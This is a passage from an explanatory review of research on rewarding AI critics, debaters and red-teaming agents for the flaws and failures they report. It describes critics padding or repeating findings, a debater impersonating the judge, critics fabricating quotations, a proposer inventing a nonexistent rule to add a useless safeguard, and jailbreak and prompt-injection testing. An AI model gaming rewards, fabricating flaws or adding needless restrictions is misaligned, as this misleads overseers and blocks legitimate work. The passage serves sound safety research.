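Kong and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller model, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. In a held-out set, the copy rewarded for both caught 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and it did not reject more valid ones. Verdicts were scored against the experts' labels, which avoids the circularity in the DeepSeek result. But the set had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few of them.

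A check of this kind can also replace human labour. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek labelled new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier several times on each proof and counted a reported flaw only when most of the meta-verifications confirmed it. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, and argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

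### A reward for matching human criticisms

Rewarding only the verdict is an even weaker check on the critique when there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two responses to a request, criticise both and say which is better. A model that guesses will be right half the time. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a small model that others had trained specially for the task. Some of these critiques were false, and others dwelt on trivial points and missed the main one.

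The Alibaba team decided to reward the critiques directly by comparing them with human criticisms of the same responses. To choose a measure of similarity, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and tested which measure best reproduced the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, the best measure was recall against all the human criticisms, which agreed with the labels 94% of the time, compared with 86% for F1 on the same criticisms.

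Recall failed as a training reward. The model learned to produce too many critiques, because each extra one might match something a person had written and wrong ones were not penalised. Its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because recall had been the best of the measures before training optimised for it.

The researchers switched to F1, calculated on the main criticisms only. A critic that chose the wrong response earned 0, while one that chose correctly earned 1, plus a bonus if the F1 of its critiques exceeded 0.5. To cover examples without human criticisms, they trained another model to predict the reward. This worked for a while, but in longer runs the critic began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses grew very long and its reward for critiques rose unreasonably, while its choices became less accurate.

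Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised the reward, but a small example suggests how it could. Suppose people made four criticisms, and the model makes four claims, two of which match. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is exactly 0.5 and there is no bonus. The model then repeats one of its matching claims six more times. If the comparison counts every repetition, eight of ten claims now match. Precision rises to 80% while recall stays at 50%. F1 is now about 0.62, so the model gets the bonus without identifying anything new. The remedy was to tell the model that makes the comparison to check for repeated arguments first.

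This experiment gives the most direct evidence in this section that rewarding findings can change what a critic does in training. The recall reward is close to rewarding each finding with no penalty for false reports, and the repetition is a form of inflating. But Wang and colleagues describe the result in only two short paragraphs of an appendix, with no counts. It establishes that the critic over-reported and makes it likely that the critic invented flaws, but they do not say how many of the surplus critiques were false.

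The team still rewarded critiques in its final 7-billion-parameter model. Trained with the F1 reward, the model averaged 64.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a version without any reward for critiques. Rewarding a critic for what it finds can evidently help, provided that surplus and duplicate findings aren't rewarded.

### Invented failures without a reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found that a model invented a problem when it had nothing to gain. They studied automatic improvement of an agent's *harness*, the software around the model that does things such as repairing its output and blocking forbidden actions. A language model, the proposer, reads records of the agent's behaviour and decides which safeguards to switch on. The proposer's score is the share of episodes with no remaining failures.

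The agent in the experiment played a simple board game. One available safeguard blocked a "special-rule violation", which in this game could only mean an illegal castling move. The move generator could not produce one, so the safeguard had nothing to block unless the researchers inserted a violation by hand. The records labelled every move as legal or illegal, and a program could check any violation the proposer cited.

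Five models each made 12 proposals for every set of records, or 60 per set. When the researchers inserted real violations, the models switched on the safeguard in all 60 runs. When all moves were legal and the records had no notable pattern, they never did. In a third set, all moves were again legal, but the same square happened to come up more than once in a few games. The models switched on the safeguard in 15 of the 60 runs for this set, explaining that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule, although the game had no such rule.

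GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, Qwen3.7-max for three and DeepSeek-V4-pro for one. The other two models had none, so the 25% average is a poor guide to how individual models behave.

Further tests showed what the invention depended on:

- Repeated squares resemble something that real board games have rules about, such as repetition in chess. When the researchers planted other patterns that no familiar game forbids, such as moves along a diagonal, the proposers invented nothing in 180 runs.
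- The original instructions said that the proposer was looking at "failing games". With neutral instructions to propose whatever the episodes warranted, the count fell from 15 to 0 of 60.
- The records did not say whether the list of rules was complete. Adding one sentence to say that it was, and that the labels were authoritative, also brought the count to 0 of 60, even with the original instructions.

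Wang and colleagues argue that this is not reward hacking, and they are right under the definition used here. The records contained no failures, so the score was already perfect and the safeguard could not raise it. The model also got no feedback from the score in these single proposals. A more likely explanation is that the model was told of failures that the records didn't contain, and it filled the gap with a rule it knew from elsewhere. The experiment can't show why GLM-5.1 was so much more prone to this than the other models. Its earlier training may have rewarded finding faults, but the results provide no evidence either way.

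Neutral instructions did not always keep out the useless safeguard when the proposer worked in rounds. The researchers built a loop that accepted any proposed safeguard that didn't lower the score and never removed one afterwards. After four rounds, the useless safeguard was in place in 11 of 60 runs, although every prompt reported a perfect score. Five of those runs used DeepSeek-V4-flash, which had invented nothing in single proposals. Repeatedly asking the proposer what to add seems to have had an effect similar to telling it that there were failures. When the loop accepted a safeguard only if the proposer cited an episode with a confirmed failure, it never adopted the useless one. It still adopted the useful safeguards in all 60 runs on records that contained real failures.

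These results come from one artificial game and mostly from one model, but they make false reports elsewhere harder to interpret. A company that rewards its agent for each vulnerability will probably also tell it to "find the vulnerabilities in this program", which presupposes that there are some. If the agent then reports imaginary ones, the cause may be the reward, the wording or both. Rewording the instructions is easy, but it doesn't change a reward used in training. To separate the two causes, a researcher could train copies of one critic with different rewards, then test each copy with instructions that presuppose flaws and with instructions that don't.

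Some designers word their prompts to discourage invented flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a model to look for bad habits that a reward model wrongly rewards. The prompt asks for one or two precise findings rather than several generic ones, and includes the sentence "An empty list is a valid answer."

### False alarms from recent critics

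In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, however, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking and report finding no evidence of it. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and to mark each of its own steps as correct or incorrect. The reward for its criticism depended on whether it marked the final answer correctly. The model marked 21% of its final answers as wrong, compared with the 29% that were wrong, and 23% of its steps as incorrect, compared with the roughly 19% that were.

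Those totals show that the critic doesn't flag every step, but it could flag about the right number and still flag the wrong ones. About half of the steps it flagged were correct, according to GPT-5-mini, which judged the individual steps. Compared with a version trained without the reward for criticism, the model flagged twice as many real errors and nearly three times as many correct steps. It detected 57% of the wrong steps instead of 32%, while its accuracy on correct steps fell from 94% to 85%. This looks like the ordinary trade-off between recall and precision. The model was rewarded for a correct verdict and not for each flaw, so we can infer little from this result about what a per-finding reward would do.

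Models can also be too lenient, especially about their own work. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Xu and colleagues trained recognised only 11% of its wrong answers. The DeepSeek team found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. In such cases, rewarding a model for finding faults may correct a real bias, at least up to a point.

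The mix of training examples also matters. When Kong and colleagues added difficult proofs, most of them flawed, to their verifier's training data, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66% to 57%. Adding repaired, correct proofs raised that share to 81%. CriticGPT's training data also consisted mostly of faulty work, which may have made it more likely to report bugs. But its developers found that critics trained without the sabotaged code performed much worse, so removing the faulty examples would not solve the problem.

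When the strongest models raise false alarms, they may more often exaggerate something harmless than invent a flaw. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. A meta-verifier that checks only whether an omission exists would confirm many of these complaints, so it also has to assess whether the omission matters.

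In code review, the measured rate of false alarms depends heavily on how programs are judged correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Jin and Chen had reported a similar effect when they asked models to explain and fix the code. Farrag (2026) repeated their test in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*. Under the original scoring, the models Farrag tested rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Farrag then found that the released checking code had never run the tests for one of the benchmarks. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the code.

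Many of the apparently invented bugs therefore came from mistakes in the answer key. The remaining effect is small and may be worth accepting. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, 10 of them with bugs, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections and yield about nine working repairs. However, some of the "fixes" to correct programs broke them, so a reviewer that invents a bug and is allowed to edit the code can create a real one.

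These reviewers were not rewarded for each bug they reported, so their error rates are a baseline for what such a reward might add. Models can also reduce false alarms when they judge reports they didn't write. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of industrial software, the best method was 93–94% accurate at telling whether warnings from conventional bug-detection tools were real or false.

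Many AI checkers can still all be wrong about real software. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security holes in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against each finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. The flaw did not exist, so the agents' errors were not independent. The researchers discovered the mistake by running a single test.

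## Does debate between AIs reward real criticism or persuasive criticism?

A critic working alone can be rewarded for inventing a flaw whenever the checker doesn't catch it. Debate adds a second AI that is rewarded for exposing invented flaws. Training models this way has improved the answers being criticized, but the critics also learned to nitpick and, when the judge was weak enough, to fabricate quotations.

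### A reward for winning the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one model gains, the other loses. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a model that wins by pointing out one flaw gets the same reward as one that wins by pointing out ten.

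"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The second model has a reason to look for that reply, because it would lose the debate if it left the objection unanswered. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand and only has to decide whether the reply answers the objection.

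The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with a theorem about idealised debaters with unlimited computing power. With such debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes working out who wins a long board game with perfect play. With only one AI, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

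"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a weak classifier, and with six pixels debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether debate discourages agents from making up flaws.

### What a rebuttal changes

Suppose a critic attacks solutions written by another model, the author. The critic earns 1 if the judge rejects the solution and 0 otherwise, and the author earns the opposite. The judge wrongly accepts a false objection 30% of the time when it hears only the critic, and 10% of the time when it also hears the author's rebuttal. A real flaw exists in 40% of solutions, the critic finds the flaw half the time, and the judge always accepts a real objection.

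| What the critic does | Average reward without rebuttal | Average reward with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Invents an objection without searching | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Searches, and concedes if it finds nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Searches, and invents an objection if it finds nothing | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Without a rebuttal, the critic earns more by inventing an objection straight away than by searching honestly. Adding a rebuttal makes honest searching the better choice of the two. For a critic that invents an objection only when its search finds nothing, the rebuttal also cuts the share of accepted objections that are false from 55% to 29%. But that critic still earns more than an honest one, which gets no reward for conceding that it found no problem.

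A penalty for failed objections would fix this, as it would for rejected bug reports. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.11 with a rebuttal and 0.43 without one.

Letting the critic agree with the author could also discourage invented criticism. The original game allows this because neither model has to oppose the other. If both give the same correct answer and the judge picks a winner at random, the second model wins half the time. Arguing for something false would win only 10% of the time, or 30% without a rebuttal. Recent training experiments usually remove this option by rewarding the critic only when the judge rejects the author's answer.

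A rebuttal helps only if the judge can tell whether it is good. Irving and colleagues worried that people assess arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. If so, a judge may accept a false objection that sounds right, however good the rebuttal is.

Rebuttals can also take more work than accusations. A critic needs one sentence to claim that a function fails on some inputs, and the author may need a page to show that it doesn't. Suppose the critic makes ten false objections and the author has room to answer three. If the judge accepts 10% of the answered objections and 30% of the unanswered ones, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9³ × 0.7⁷, or about 94%. Irving and colleagues counter this with a rule that a debater wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, so every extra false objection gives the author another easy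 way to win. They admit that human judges may find the rule unintuitive and go on believing unanswered points.

### Errors that nobody can locate

An honest critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*, in *Debate update* in 2020. They had run debates, many about physics, with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several other problems, such as evasive and ambiguous answers, but had no fix for this one.

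Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that it has smaller prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits the argument into two steps: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above it. The honest opponent knows that at least one step is false but can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie. Splitting the steps further doesn't help.

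Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. The physics debates worried them more because debaters could make such arguments look like honest reasoning. They did this by repeatedly relying on plausible subclaims that each had about an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. After enough of these, the dishonest debater's argument rested on several false premises, and the debater didn't know which ones they were.

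An honest critic that can't locate the flaw in an argument can say only that there is one somewhere. If the judge rewards that claim, a critic can earn the reward by making it about any long argument, including a sound one. If the judge doesn't, an author can win with a flawed argument if the flaw is hard enough to find. Spot checks don't help much. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one mistake, checking 20 steps at random misses the mistake 98% of the time, and the judge then sees only correct steps, as it would in a sound argument.

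Asking debaters for probabilities helps only partly. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater claims 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a logarithmic scoring rule, under which the exaggerated estimate scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the step is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so the honest estimate does better on average. But the rule requires someone to find out whether the step was true, and with an obfuscated argument the debate may never reach the false step.

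### Scoring the critic's estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a whole game around such estimates. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. In that last round, the prover earns

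a × (outcome − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, and the outcome is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if the prover bet that p was too low, −1 if it bet that p was too high, and 0 if it accepted p. The estimator gets the negative of this amount. In earlier rounds, the estimator's own probabilities for the next level take the judge's place, so the prover earns by showing that the estimates contradict each other. The stakes rise each round.

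Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. The estimator has expressed its doubt in a form that the game can score, without having found the flaw.

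Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the estimator gives a probability of 90% just to cast doubt. The prover gains 0.1 every time. If the estimator gave 50%, the prover would gain 0.5. The estimator is therefore penalized for unfounded doubt, and the penalty grows as it casts more doubt.

A loss of 0.1 is small, though, if the argument needs all ten subclaims to hold and a little doubt about each is enough to defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. A higher ρ means a more fragile argument. An argument that fails when any one of its ten steps fails has a ρ of 10. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies favour the drug has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable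 studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

They prove two results for an argument with d levels:

- An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the probability that the prover's original answer is correct. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and it can make the error η smaller by using more.

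A prover that is always wrong therefore earns at most η. Its payoff distinguishes it from an honest prover only if η is smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed payoff. With three levels, that guaranteed payoff is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Since the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², the more fragile argument, with ρ at 10, needs about 1,500 times as much computation, other things being equal. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level.

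If no stable argument exists, the game rejects correct claims but still doesn't reward false ones. In code review, good code could lose unless its author supplies enough tests that the case for it doesn't depend on any one of them.

The guarantees also assume that the person judging the last subclaim is right and that training finds the strategies in the proof. The main theorem in the original version had an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

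In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with a version of this game, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. They also didn't test hidden errors, so their results are weak evidence against the protocol.

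### What critics learned in training

Simpler forms of debate training have worked better. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as debaters trained against each other. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

In the most informative experiment so far, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems and didn't change during training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the author, the author earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

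Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the author didn't develop this trick, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The difference in peaks is small, and the stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

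The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. By late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, though it had often done so early on. It learned to point out steps that the author had skipped, but also to complain about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic ended up behaving the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against them, as one would expect when conceding earns no reward.

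Even this result required the team to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict the players.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. During training, the critic now invented problems, routinely making up quotations from the author's solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the question. The researchers base this description on a partly automated reading of transcripts and don't give a rate. Adding a rebuttal made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable, and the author became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger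 judge and no rebuttal. However, the author's rebuttals also filled up with capital letters and accusations.

Two further runs suggest that the critic's false objections weren't simply due to an inability to recognise correct solutions. When the team rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent.

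Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues, working at the same time on easier problems, also found that debate training made the author more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with false critiques. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants good solutions and discards the critiques, but it is a serious problem for a company that wants to use the critic to find bugs.

One remedy might be to keep the critic but not train it to win. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 by simulating training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, logic and proof problems, and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the solutions and critiques that scored best with a weaker judge. On the programming and proof problems, adding a critic reduced the tendency to select solutions that merely fooled the judge. Favouring the most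 effective critiques made almost no difference to accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest the opposite. Critics that they didn't train did no better than having no critic, and neither did a version that allowed draws, which should have made it easier to concede. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run, so Arcadia's result may not carry over to such runs. Nobody has yet settled whether the critic needs a reward for winning.

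### Judges that check and judges that repeat

Critics can be useful without raising many false alarms when they aren't rewarded for winning and are free to agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such critics, without training them, on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting only the answer's author argue. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones.

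In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Such a judge would reward made-up criticism if it was stated confidently. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, which is consistent with the critics having little reason to bluff. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

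People can be poor judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technical developments across five experiments. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The researchers arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one side didn't improve it.

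The improvement is real, but the false side still won about 42% of the time. If these debaters had received a reward for winning, arguing for the false statement would have earned 0.42 on average, far more than the 0.10 in the example above. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

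### When the author and the critic are the same model

Kenton and colleagues used a single model for both roles, with different instructions for each. Such a model might plant easy flaws as the author to find them as the critic, but their reward rule leaves little to gain from this. For example, if an honest solution would earn the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and an obvious mistake would change this to 0.05 and 0.95, the model's total reward is 1 in both cases.

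A per-finding reward could break this balance. If the critic earned 1 for each accepted flaw and the author lost only 0.4 for making it, every planted flaw would raise their combined reward by 0.6. Irving and colleagues warn against a similar change, in which both models earn a reward for appearing honest. The models could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

Giving each role its own reward is a separate safeguard. Training adjusts the author's solutions according to the author's reward, so it makes solutions with easily found flaws less likely, however much the critic gains afterwards. This would not stop a model that planned around its combined reward from both roles. The fixed total matters more for such a model, but the total wasn't perfectly fixed in this experiment. The critic lost reward for exceeding the word limit, so an obvious flaw that takes few words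 to explain could in principle have raised the total slightly.

Irving and colleagues also feared a cycle in which both models become honest and lose the ability to detect lies, after which lying is rewarded again. Kenton and colleagues looked for this cycle by pitting authors and critics from nearby stages of training against each other, and saw no clear cycles.

Kenton and colleagues didn't test for collusion directly, but they instructed the author to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as in the normal runs. The author's reward was evidently strong enough to remove deliberate errors caused by an instruction. Errors that a model had learned in earlier training might be harder to remove, but they left that test for later work.

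## What do AI red teams learn when they are scored on the failures they provoke?

A *red-teaming agent* is an AI that searches for inputs or situations that make another system, the target, fail or misbehave. Critics and debaters comment on work that already exists, but a red-teaming agent helps cause every failure it reports, because the target is responding to something the agent wrote. Agents trained with a reward for each failure have found real weaknesses, but they have also often learned to repeat one trick, and some wrote the harmful content themselves.

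### The basic training loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described the loop that later work builds on. One language model writes a question and the target answers it. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, then estimates the probability p that the answer is offensive. The question-writer's reward is

−log(1 − p)

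An answer that the classifier considers 50% likely to be offensive earns about 0.7, and one at 99% earns about 4.6.

The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before any training, the question-writer produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an answer that the classifier labeled offensive. After reinforcement learning with only a weak penalty for diverging from its original version, over 40% did. But 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the question-writer had converged on one kind of question that worked, so the questions showed much less about the different ways the chatbot could fail.

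### When the judge is wrong

Researchers usually summarise red-teaming results by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or a language model with written instructions. Any response that the judge wrongly counts as harmful raises the rate, and also raises the red team's reward if the judge is used in training.

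Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many judges overstate the success of jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input meant to get a model past its safety training, and an empty one gets a useless answer. The team tried to reproduce a technique with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 responses to various jailbreaks and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the responses 0.48 higher than people did, and four judges that used language models scored them 0.15 to 0.35 higher.

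Jailbreaks that overcome refusals tend to make the target less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o as it answered harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce the worst answers. An agent rewarded whenever its target doesn't refuse could therefore learn to confuse the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that inputs which make the target hallucinate may fool judges more often, and so look more effective than they are.

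The StrongREJECT judge scores each response by

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but says nothing specific or convincing gets 0. On average, this judge's scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings. Another strict judge, described in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), first extracts the parts of a response that bear on the harmful question and then checks whether they answer it completely.

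Even a small false acceptance rate matters when real successes are rare. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. The judge that looked for refusal phrases wrongly accepted less than 3% of the other 992, but those 27 responses made up 40% of the successes it reported. OpenAI's moderation tool reported 58 successes, of which 45 were false, and missed 35 of the 48 real ones. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned weapons. With only one annotator, some of the labels are open to dispute, but a refusal is hard to mistake for a harmful answer.

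The rules for counting successes can also change the rate. With one of the judges, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% or 1.3% from the same scores, depending on the threshold. Some researchers allow ten attempts and count a success if any of them works. Under that rule, if a judge mistakes 5% of harmless responses for successful attacks and its mistakes are independent, a target that never fails will appear to fail about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

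Those studies measured judges outside training. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewards in a training loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where an agent attacks the safeguards around the bank's language models. The team picked out 274 attacks that the judge, Opus 4.8, had counted as successes for reasons that looked doubtful. One author reviewed them by hand and found that none had achieved its assigned goal. Because the team selected suspicious cases, the result doesn't give a false acceptance rate. It also doesn't show that the agent had learned to exploit the judge.

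In these errors, the target may have misbehaved, but not in the way the agent was assigned to provoke. In the team's hypothetical example, an agent has to obtain a cake recipe and the target reveals someone's phone number instead. A judge that checks only whether something went wrong will count this as a success. Another judge rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. A third, trained on Opus's decisions, agreed with Opus on 92% of new cases, but that is not evidence that either was right.

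### Supplying the harm

Some agents come closer to planting a problem. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers that a Microsoft team trained to hold conversations with a target. A common failure was that the attacker answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to answer it. The team set part of the reward to zero when the attacker's message was laid out like an answer.

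Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, took a similar precaution with OpenAI's red-teaming agent. They rejected any attack that already contained forbidden content and only required the target to put it in another form. Because the attacker wrote the substance, such a failure gives a malicious user nothing new, even though a judge given only the output would correctly label it harmful.

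GPT-Red mostly looks for *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in web pages, emails or files to take control of an AI agent that reads them. It could cheat by changing parts of the test that a real attacker couldn't reach. Wallace and colleagues therefore let it edit only one piece of outside content or a few unprotected files, and give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules. They don't say how often it tried to cheat.

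### One weakness, many reports

If every successful attack earns the same reward, the attacker has no reason to look for a second weakness after finding the first. Counting each variant of an attack as a separate discovery inflates the number of weaknesses found. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a target that didn't change, then sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks.

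Repeated attacks on the same weakness can be useful, since a developer may need many examples to train it away. But they make the number of successful attacks a poor guide to the number of weaknesses.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning often made attacks less diverse, and that researchers responded by adding a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) uses such a reward. It measures diversity by how many words the attacks share and by how far apart they are in a numerical representation of their meaning. An agent could improve the first measure just by rewording an old attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards new styles or tactics.

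Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the kind of variety the designer rewards matters. Their attackers also narrowed to a few approaches, and the researchers tried two remedies that encourage variety in individual words or word fragments. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. The researchers propose rewarding new strategies, though someone would then have to judge when two strategies are really different.

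Training the attacker against many defenders can help too. In OpenAI's early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders with different strengths, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one run with nine defenders, an attack that worked on one often failed on others.

### Is it entrapment?

An agent can also earn its reward by building an elaborate situation that gives the target strong reasons to misbehave. The misbehaviour is real and the judge is right to count it, but the target might never do the same in ordinary use. People object to police entrapment for a similar reason, since the suspect might not have committed the crime if officers hadn't talked them into it.

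*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this objection to research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Many of the studies use fictional scenarios that seem crafted to encourage unethical behaviour. Such studies show that a model can behave badly, but are relatively weak evidence of how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists similar weaknesses, including prompts that may lead a model to play the part of an evil AI. It still concludes that the research points to concerning behaviour, and looks for better evidence in incidents from real use.

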